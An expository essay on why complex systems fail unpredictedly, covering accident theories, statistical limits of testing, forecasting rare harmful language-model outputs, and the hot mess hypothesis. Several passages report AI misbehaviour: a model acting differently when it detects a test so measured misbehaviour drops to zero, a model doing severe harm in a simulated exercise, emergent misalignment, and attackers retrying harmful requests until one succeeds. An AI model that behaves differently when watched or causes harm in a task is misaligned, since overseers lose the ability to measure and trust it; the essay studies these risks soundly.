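Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that complexity and coupling increase risk but deny that they make accidents inevitable. Perrow's classification of whole industries predicts their accident records poorly. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and commercial aircraft had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining and manufacturing, which includes oil refineries, ranked lower on his chart but have often been more dangerous.

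Perrow had anticipated part of this. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he conceded that he might have inferred a system's complexity from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. He called this a "possible circularity" and said a proper test would need stricter definitions and systems he had not already examined.

Leveson and colleagues would classify particular designs instead of industries, because engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple the parts. The Flash Crash supports this view, since futures and shares belonged to the same industry and faced the same shock, but only the futures market had a pause that stopped all trading. However, looser designs are often slower or less efficient, so engineers may still have reasons to accept tight coupling when they know how to avoid it.

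They also object that Perrow treats redundancy (backups) as the only way to improve safety. Engineers can also remove a hazard, often by simplifying the system, as ESA planned to do by switching off Ariane 5's alignment program at lift-off.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues looked for organisations that seemed to escape Perrow's prediction, and studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among others. According to an early account quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*, they were puzzled that the best of these organisations were nearly free of errors. People usually learn by trial and error, but in these organisations the first error could leave no chance to try again.

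The theory of high-reliability organisations holds that the right habits can prevent system accidents. According to Leveson and colleagues, later versions of the theory list five such habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to accept simple interpretations, attention to day-to-day operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to experience. Frontline workers may even need to break a foolish rule to keep the system safe.

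The definition of a high-reliability organisation is weak. Roberts suggested asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and counting it as highly reliable if the answer is in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organisation would pass. A plant that could explode at any second, and did so once a day, would still get through 86,399 seconds each day without an explosion, which is enough to meet Roberts's test.

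They also argue that the organisations in these studies were easier cases. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which was not true of the people who trained the insecure-code models.

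The recommended habits can still help. Israeli commanders practiced one of them, preoccupation with failure, when they reported the Patriot's drift before it had caused a disaster. The benefit of breaking rules is more doubtful. Ding describes how the commander of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had grown used to running its navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards. In August 2017 the crew became confused about which station controlled the ship, and it hit a tanker, killing ten sailors.

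The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. Ding quotes him as writing that they rest on "conflicting visions" of how far anyone can perfect a complex organisation. Sagan's history contains many near misses but no accidental nuclear war. Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take this as proof of luck or of strong defences. In Ding's example from 1979, training data entered the missile warning computers just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against an attack that did not exist. The coincidence supports Perrow, but nobody launched a missile, which supports his opponents.

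Leveson and colleagues argue that both sides confuse reliability with safety. Ariane 5 was destroyed even though its guidance units were reliable in the sense that they met their specification.

### Hazards that people got used to

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained disaster differently in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in one of the booster rockets. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise her argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had documented damage to the O-rings for years, and each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage looked more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying because freezing weather was forecast, but managers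 overruled them. By then the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. An organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and people gradually come to regard the violation as normal. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The NASA managers were experienced and sincerely believed the launch was safe.

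The 2003 Patriot losses fit this description well. Tests had repeatedly shown the system misclassifying targets, and exercises had shown poor IFF performance, but neither led to an adequate repair. Pilots had noticed too, and Ding quotes one who said Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis", meaning that their radars had singled out friendly aircraft as targets. During the invasion, an American F-16 pilot fired on and destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto him, though nobody was hurt.

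Vaughan's explanation fits Ariane 5 less well. The engineers trusted the software because it had worked on Ariane 4, but they had not seen an anomaly. The same is true of Waymo's confirmation requests. Many of the cases involve relying on past success, but Vaughan's explanation also requires a sign of trouble that people saw and accepted.

Ding gives another reason why known faults survive. The US military usually buys software in fixed stages, setting requirements first and having users test the product near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley, the Army psychologist, told him about an early control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. People found the problem so late in the process that the warning could fail without anyone becoming complacent.

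### One accident, two readings

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues most strongly against the idea that such failures are unforeseeable. It calls it a common misconception that disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger were freak accidents, and says the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon" for social, political and economic reasons. It describes how risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran an internal test that revealed the danger of rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model and collapsed about two and a half years later.

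Yet Kroll and colleagues also follow Perrow in writing that designers would probably have redesigned a system if they had foreseen its failure. The two claims are compatible only if "known" means that someone in the organisation knew something. Their account of Challenger supports this reading, since some people in the many teams involved knew about the O-rings, but NASA as a whole did not act on that knowledge. An engineer can therefore know about a hazard that still surprises the manager who approves the launch. This does not cover Ariane 5, where one group knew the trajectory and another knew the code, but apparently nobody combined the two.

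Both camps claim some of the same accidents. Scharre lists Challenger among the disasters whose causes nobody anticipated, which is hard to defend given the engineers' warning. Three Mile Island is the textbook example for Perrow's theory, but Barkett and colleagues point to years of improvised workarounds at the plant. They rightly call their reading complementary to Perrow's, because workarounds can explain the plant's poor condition, while complexity explains why the operators could not understand what it was doing on the morning of the accident.

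Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers now face the same pressures as NASA and Boeing. They look for four mechanisms and find all of them: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, an internal division of labour that keeps information from decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. Developers compete to release models, treat an uneventful release as evidence of safety, and write and enforce their own safety policies. Several safety researchers have resigned, complaining that products came before safety.

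The GPT-4o update partly supports this argument. OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than its testers' unease, so in practice the burden of proof fell on the testers. But this was one decision over a short period, not years of drift, and OpenAI had no standing rule that let such doubts block a release. Kroll and colleagues stress that permission to raise a concern does little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. OpenAI later promised a change of this kind.

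Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three disasters they chose, which have unusually full records, can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also acknowledge that resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with either drift or companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that a company that is learning would change its policies after new safety findings, while one that is drifting would change them after competitors' moves. OpenAI and Anthropic added new controls after incidents of their own, which looks like learning, though it took harm or a near miss to prompt it. Nobody has yet systematically compared policy changes against these two triggers.

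### Judging a warning after the event

The warning that stands out after an accident may have been one of thousands that people had to consider beforehand. According to Dulac and colleagues, the space shuttle had just over 4,000 critical components and, at any one time, more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing it to fly with a possible problem unresolved.

Suppose that one of 3,000 open problems will destroy the next shuttle. A careful reviewer has a 90 percent chance of flagging it, but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. She will flag about 150 harmless problems, so the chance that any particular flagged problem is the fatal one is

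0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 150) ≈ 0.6 percent.

After an accident, an investigator starts from the broken part and works back to a single memo that seems impossible to miss. The O-ring warning was much better than most warnings, because the engineers named the part and the danger of cold, and asked for a delay while managers could still grant one.

Hindsight affects Perrow's side as well. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a notice of his book's second edition, said that investigators of disasters now "look for, and often find" unexpected interactions. A determined investigator of a complicated system can nearly always find such an interaction, just as one looking for missed warnings can nearly always find an ignored memo.

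Evidence from before an accident is less open to this problem. Ding uses a report by government auditors on the testing of Aegis, the combat system of the cruiser USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the ship's crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The auditors published their report three weeks later but had finished their interviews in March. They found that crews in tests could guess the direction, timing and type of an attack. This is good evidence that the Navy could have known its tests were unrealistic. But the auditors had also examined five other weapon systems, so their report did not single out Aegis as the one about to cause a disaster.

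It is fairer to ask whether a warning justified action at the time than whether somebody knew. The answer depends on how specific the warning was, how many other warnings there were, and how much time and money a response would have taken. The Project Office has a weak defence for Dhahran. Even if its technicians had more urgent faults to fix, they had a measurement and a remedy that took about a minute. OpenAI's managers have a better defence because they had only a vague complaint. To fix the faults seen in 2003 beforehand, the Army would have needed new software and better training, both expensive, but it had seen the same faults for years.

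The insecure-code experiment is at the other extreme, because the people in Evans's informal survey did not expect the result, and there was no known warning to act on.

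## Why testing and analysis miss these failures

When nobody has warned of a failure, developers depend on tests to find it before it does harm. Tests find many faults, but a system can pass them all and still fail. This is partly for statistical reasons, which more testing can help with if there is time and money for it. Other causes remain however long the testing lasts.

### How much a clean record proves

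Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester with *n* clean trials can then ask how large *p* would have to be to make such a record surprising. Statisticians often set the limit at a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

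*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

This value is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the system would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing every trial without a failure. After 300 failure-free trials the bound is 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but reducing the bound by a factor of ten always takes ten times as many failure-free trials.

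The 200 acceptance tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment could therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 percent, and even the worst of the 27 programs failed less often than that. Cruise's cars drove about five million miles before one of them dragged a pedestrian, which could rule out only rates above one failure per 1.7 million miles, about six times the company's highest estimate of the flaw's rate.

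### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system, and each aircraft has many such systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was unreasonable, since engineers quantified every other risk.

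By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to support this figure, or about 342,000 years with one copy of the system. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, works through a stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

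Testers normally repair the faults they find, so the software improves during testing. Butler and Finelli examined whether they could extrapolate this improvement instead of waiting for it. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

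Faults that cause frequent failures show up early in testing, and the faults that remain cause failures only rarely. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, testing had lasted, after 40 failures, 22 times as long as the average time the software could then run without failing. After 130 failures, it had lasted 70 times as long. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

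Testing works much better for systems that rarely have to act. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant does nothing until something else goes wrong, so testers can simulate one emergency after another. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 emergencies, they need about 30,000 simulations without a failure, which takes about three weeks at one a minute. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He adds that only following a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk, but accepts that quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case.

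Reliability requirements can also be too strict to verify by testing. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a proposed British reactor whose protection system had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Testing this with three billion failure-free simulations, at one a minute, would take 5,700 years. Faster computers help, but then the main doubt is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

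### What engineers knew before the test

Nobody approaches a new aircraft computer knowing nothing about it. Its designers have used trusted methods and kept the design simple, and this ought to count for something. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 analysis allows for it by using Bayes's rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. For an observer who starts out in complete ignorance, *t*₀ hours without a failure make the chance of another *t* hours without one equal to

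*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer would put the chance of another 1,000 at 50 percent and the chance of another million at about 0.1 percent. To have a 50 percent chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion.

An observer with a strong prior belief can reach high confidence sooner, but most of that confidence comes from the belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, after a 1,000-hour test, must essentially have believed in those odds before the test. A good track record does not justify such a strong prior belief. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes out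 of ten, that chance is 11 ÷ 12, so there is still about an 8 percent chance that the next product falls short.

Very reliable software does exist, but this argument is about what people can know in advance. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. However, that record came from many switches in actual use. Some practitioners conclude that engineers should not attach probabilities to design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it, and that a calculation showing limited grounds for confidence helps whoever has to approve the system. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough "are so often wrong", and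 does not blame this on dishonesty.

### Miles for a self-driving car

In the United States, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do as well or better. The figures below use 95 percent confidence. The last row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

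| Aim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a rate 20 percent better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The top row applies the 3 ÷ *n* rule again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before offering the cars to the public.

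Ten years later, Waymo is approaching the smaller figures. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March and over four million more each week. At that pace, it would pass 275 million in the summer of 2026. This does not settle whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, because the top row allows no deaths and Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. In that combined category, its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. An improvement that large can be detected in far fewer miles than one of 20 percent, so Kalra and Paddock's longest estimates were too pessimistic for injuries. But their main conclusion holds, since nearly all of this evidence comes from cars that were already on public roads without a driver.

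The miles also have to come from the same system in the same use. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's data cover only urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. The company also keeps changing its software, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount. Strictly, each update requires new evidence that it introduced no fault.

*Driving to Safety* assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's 2025 mailing-list post, describes later work that also takes into account what a developer could justifiably claim before any driving. The researcher considers this more realistic, because nobody would build an autonomous car without extensive precautions, but still finds strong claims hard to prove.

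### One in a million, a billion times

Language models handle far more queries than any developer can test. Evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, and its developer tries 10,000. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

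1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent.

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of finding none. In a billion real queries, the expected number of dangerous answers is 1,000, so some are nearly certain after release. The perfect test result is consistent with this because, at 95 percent confidence, it rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion queries. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the developer would need to test about three million queries.

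A company can run three million queries more easily than it can fly an aircraft for three billion hours. But a person or a program must still judge the answers, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms for every three real cases.

### Tests from the wrong conditions

All these calculations assume that tests resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of that use, and that nobody knows how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

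A small share of untested conditions can dominate the total. Suppose a system fails once in a million trials under ordinary conditions, which make up 99.9 percent of its use. In the other 0.1 percent, it fails one time in ten. Its overall failure rate is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Testers who sample only the ordinary conditions will measure one in a million, and further tests of the same kind will only make them more certain of a figure that is 100 times too low. Ariane 5's guidance units had passed rigorous tests, but none used the new rocket's trajectory.

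The remedy is to test the missing conditions, but somebody has to know what they are, which is especially hard for a learned system. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) points out that a data set is finite, while the physical world usually has no limit on what can happen. The world also changes, sometimes suddenly, after the developers have collected their data.

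### Too many combinations

An engineer who finds that a beam holds ten tonnes can be confident that it holds five. But a program may handle the inputs 4 and 6 correctly and fail on 5, because different code deals with 5. Littlewood and Strigini write that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not under too much of some identifiable stress. This makes it difficult to build a safety margin into software the way engineers do with beams.

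Testing every combination of conditions is possible only for very small systems. Thirty on/off conditions have about a billion combinations, which a computer running 1,000 tests a second can cover in 12 days. With 60 conditions, it would need more than 36 million years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are just ten words or fragments long.

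Most combinations of circumstances are harmless, so testers choose the ones that seem important or likely. This misses accidents that need several unusual circumstances at once. Suppose a collision like Cruise's requires five independent circumstances, each occurring on one trip in 100. Testers may see each one many times, but all five will coincide on only one trip in ten billion. Once someone has thought of the combination, testers can stage it on a test track in an afternoon.

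### People and models that respond to the situation

Users adapt their queries to the model, so the queries are not random draws from a fixed list. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adjust their wording to the model they are attacking, and that ordinary users find new uses for a model as they learn what it can do. The growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice is one example.

An attacker can defeat a safeguard that looks strong just by trying many times. If a harmful request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. This is the 3 ÷ *n* rule in reverse. Jones and colleagues found in their experiments that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to work. An attacker who finds a better wording can also share it, so a request that was rare during testing becomes common.

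A model can also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 percent of the conversations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.1 percent. If it recognises every test, they will measure zero however many tests they run. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since training may have taught the model different habits for the two settings.

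A test can also overstate the danger if the model recognises it as a test. This may have happened in Anthropic's simulated exercise, where Mythos 5 did severe harm in situations it had called at least partly fake. Repeating such an exercise makes the measured rate more precise but does not show whether the model would behave the same way in a real situation.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof avoids the problem of numbers, because it can cover every possible input at once. In the house with the gas boiler and the extractor fan, suppose a controller follows the rule

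fan on = humid AND NOT burning.

While the boiler is burning, "NOT burning" is false, so any AND statement that includes it is also false. The controller therefore never turns the fan on while the boiler burns, whatever the humidity, and nobody has to test every possible reading to confirm this.

Engineers use proofs to show that a design has a property, such as releasing an output only when two modules agree. They can also prove that finished code matches its formal specification. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people and proof-checking programs make mistakes, and that no one can tell from a flawed proof how often the system will fail. Better tools can reduce this problem. They also describe a more fundamental limit, which is that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

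The fan controller's proof is about a signal labelled "burning". If the sensor breaks, or the family installs a gas fire that the controller doesn't know about, the proof remains valid but fumes still come down the chimney. In the first section's terms, a proof is a very strong form of verification, but validation depends on people who understand the house.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. By 2011 they found the tools had improved and engineers had more experience with them. But nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, so the reliability of proofs remained unknown.

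For learned systems the difficulty comes earlier, because there is no complete specification to verify them against. Kroll and Berzins note that engineers can still set bounds and prove that anything the system learns within them is safe, for a stated definition of "safe". For example, a proof might show that a robotaxi's software never commands a speed above a fixed limit. But proving that it recognises every pedestrian would require a formal definition of how a pedestrian appears to its sensors, which developers cannot write. Kroll and Berzins add that even proofs about bounds rest on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true.

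### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to get more information from the same number of test queries. An ordinary test records whether each answer was harmful. They instead estimated each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer each time it receives that query. A model may refuse a request in every test and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying. These probabilities vary widely between queries, and the method uses the highest ones to predict the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

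It works in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

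The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In powers of ten, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives the last three rows:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ *p* of the worst query | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
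|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen no harmful answer would have reason to expect trouble at a million.

In the main experiment, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of queries and compared them with the results for larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, the share was 72 percent and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the 28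 percent outside that range must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, did worse. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

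Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to calculate but misses the same instructions worded differently. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. There, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst query would have more than a one-half chance of producing an answer with the keyword. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's choice there may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

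The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the number of test queries, because checking them against billions would cost too much. They also rely on real queries coming from the same source as the test queries, so they do not account for users who adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest using real queries to continue forecasting after release, which would reduce this problem. Developers can also search deliberately for prompts that cause a behaviour, but they may find cases too rare to matter or search among the wrong kinds of prompts.

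The method also needs a rule for deciding whether an answer counts as the behaviour in question, so someone has to name the behaviour before anyone can estimate its probability. This is easy for chemical weapons, because people have long worried about them. The method would not have helped with emergent misalignment, which was unknown but not rare. At the 20 percent rate that Betley's team measured in GPT-4o, a tester who had thought to ask the same questions would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing a misaligned reply within 14 answers.

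## The case for concern without a misaligned goal

Many warnings about advanced AI concern a system that pursues an aim its developers never intended. But developers who cannot list a system's failures before its release have reason to worry about it even if it has no such aim. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Complex automated systems have repeatedly caused harm that nobody had predicted.
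2. Whatever defeated prediction in those cases is at least as strong in advanced AI.
3. Advanced AI systems are gaining authority, speed and reach.
4. Their unpredicted failures therefore deserve serious attention, whatever goals the systems have.

The conclusion is only about attention. Someone can accept it without believing that a disaster is likely or that companies should stop building AI.

### Accidents that nobody predicted

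Taken literally, the claim about history covers only four of the nine events compared earlier: Ariane 5, the Cruise collision, Waymo's backlog and the insecure-code models, the last of which harmed nobody. Each of the other five had some kind of warning, and people still disagree about how much the organisations in charge should have learned from it. The argument works just as well with the weaker claim that, in all eight events outside the laboratory, capable organisations wrongly thought their arrangements were safe enough.

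These events are good evidence that there will be more accidents, but the deadliest of them killed 28 people, far fewer than a global catastrophe would.

### Unknown failures in learned systems

Learned systems are harder to study than older systems in some ways. They have no complete specification, they may react to signs of testing, and a little training on one subject can change their behavior on unrelated ones. In other ways they are easier to study, because researchers can rerun an agent from a chosen moment, which nobody can do with a stock market.

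In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training a model to growing something and calls it "more an art than a science". But he hopes that studying a model's internal activity will let researchers work out what it would do in situations they cannot test. Similarly, opening a watch that ticks normally can reveal a weakness that will break it next month. So far, studying models this way has worked best when researchers knew what they were looking for, as with OpenAI's toxic persona feature.

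The premise is therefore most convincing for failures that nobody has thought of. If someone can name a behaviour, there are more ways to look for it in a learned system than in a rocket.

### Copies, speed and tools

The claim about authority, speed and reach rests partly on observation and partly on forecasts. Anthropic's agents worked for up to 34 hours with tools that could change other people's computers, and Amodei reports that AI now writes much of the company's code. He expects systems that work alone for weeks, in millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought such systems could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He has unusually good information about their development, but also a commercial interest in it.

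The number of copies matters because a fault that appears once in a million hours of operation would appear about once an hour across a million copies. If the fault had a shared trigger, such as a date or a news event, all the copies could fail together.

This premise differs from the others because people can make it false. Companies and governments decide how much access to give an AI system, and they could give it less.

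### From an accident to a catastrophe

The argument covers accidents of every size, so it does not establish a threat to humanity's survival. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that an AI catastrophe would not require hostility or consciousness. But they point out that aircraft crashes and market collapses are familiar, and such failures alone do not make AI an exceptional danger.

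They describe a typical route from a failure to an outcome such as extinction. The failure has serious effects in the world, these spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a catastrophe for civilisation follows, preservation and recovery fail too, and the loss becomes permanent. Each of these six steps needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, but some invented ones show how much depends on them. If each step follows the one before it with probability *s*, the chance of the whole sequence is

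*s*⁶.

This is 53 percent if *s* is 0.9, 1.6 percent if it is 0.5, and one in a million if it is 0.1. Accidents like those that have already happened provide evidence about the early steps but very little about the later ones. Sienicki and Sienicki add that there are other routes. Without any single disaster, people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back.

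### The hot mess hypothesis

The argument applies whatever goals a system has, but what researchers should work on still depends on which kind of failure to expect. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned a common assumption in warnings about AI, that a superintelligent machine would pursue one aim with great consistency. He argued that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly sabotage their own plans. He proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

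To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists, one of whom did two of the three tasks. Four listed 60 entities to rank: machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each group of living creatures, organisations and models, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

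Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters were few and had similar backgrounds, and they mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. They may also have judged some behavior incoherent because they did not understand the plan behind it. He suggested that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but that people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

Lower coherence does not necessarily make a system less powerful. Sohl-Dickstein treats effective ability as roughly total ability multiplied by the share the system uses coherently. If total ability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 80 to 30 percent, effective ability still rises from 8 to 30.

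He expected an incoherent system to surprise people less than one with a hidden goal. A consistent but subtly misaligned system might cooperate until its aim conflicted with human interests, while an incoherent one would obviously misbehave throughout its development. Developers would notice this only if the system misbehaved often enough for it to appear in tests.

### Measuring how errors vary

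Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues later replaced the survey with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of its results around their average. Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

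error incoherence = variance ÷ error.

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

A task with only two outcomes shows how this works. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model succeeds with probability *p*. The right result is 1, so each failure adds a squared error of 1 and each success adds none, for an average of 1 − *p*. The average score is *p*, which makes bias² equal to (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the two parts add up correctly:

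(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*.

Dividing the variance by the error gives

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = *p*.

On a single question, then, error incoherence equals the success rate. A model that fails more often has lower incoherence.

Two models that are both right 70 percent of the time can differ in incoherence. If one always fails the same 3 questions in 10, its error of 0.3 is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. If the other fails every question 30 percent of the time, its error is also 0.3, but 0.09 comes from bias and 0.21 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.7. Incoherence is also the chance that a new attempt will succeed on a question that an earlier attempt failed.

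Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for programming tasks, where each unit test either passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions, they used two other measures, the Brier score and KL divergence. Both compare the probabilities a model gives to all the options with the right answer, but KL divergence uses logarithms, so confident mistakes count heavily. The table applies their formulas to the two models, assuming four options and full confidence in one answer each time.

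| Measure | Always fails the same 3 in 10, with the same wrong answers | Fails each question 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0 | 0.7 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| KL divergence | 0 | Almost 1 |

The Brier result is 0.7 if the wrong answers to a question are always the same and 0.8 if they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. All three measures distinguish the two models, but they give different values for the second, so 0.7 on one measure does not mean the same as 0.7 on another. The main results for leading models use KL divergence with answers stated as probabilities, a format that lets a model express doubt and lowers the extreme values.

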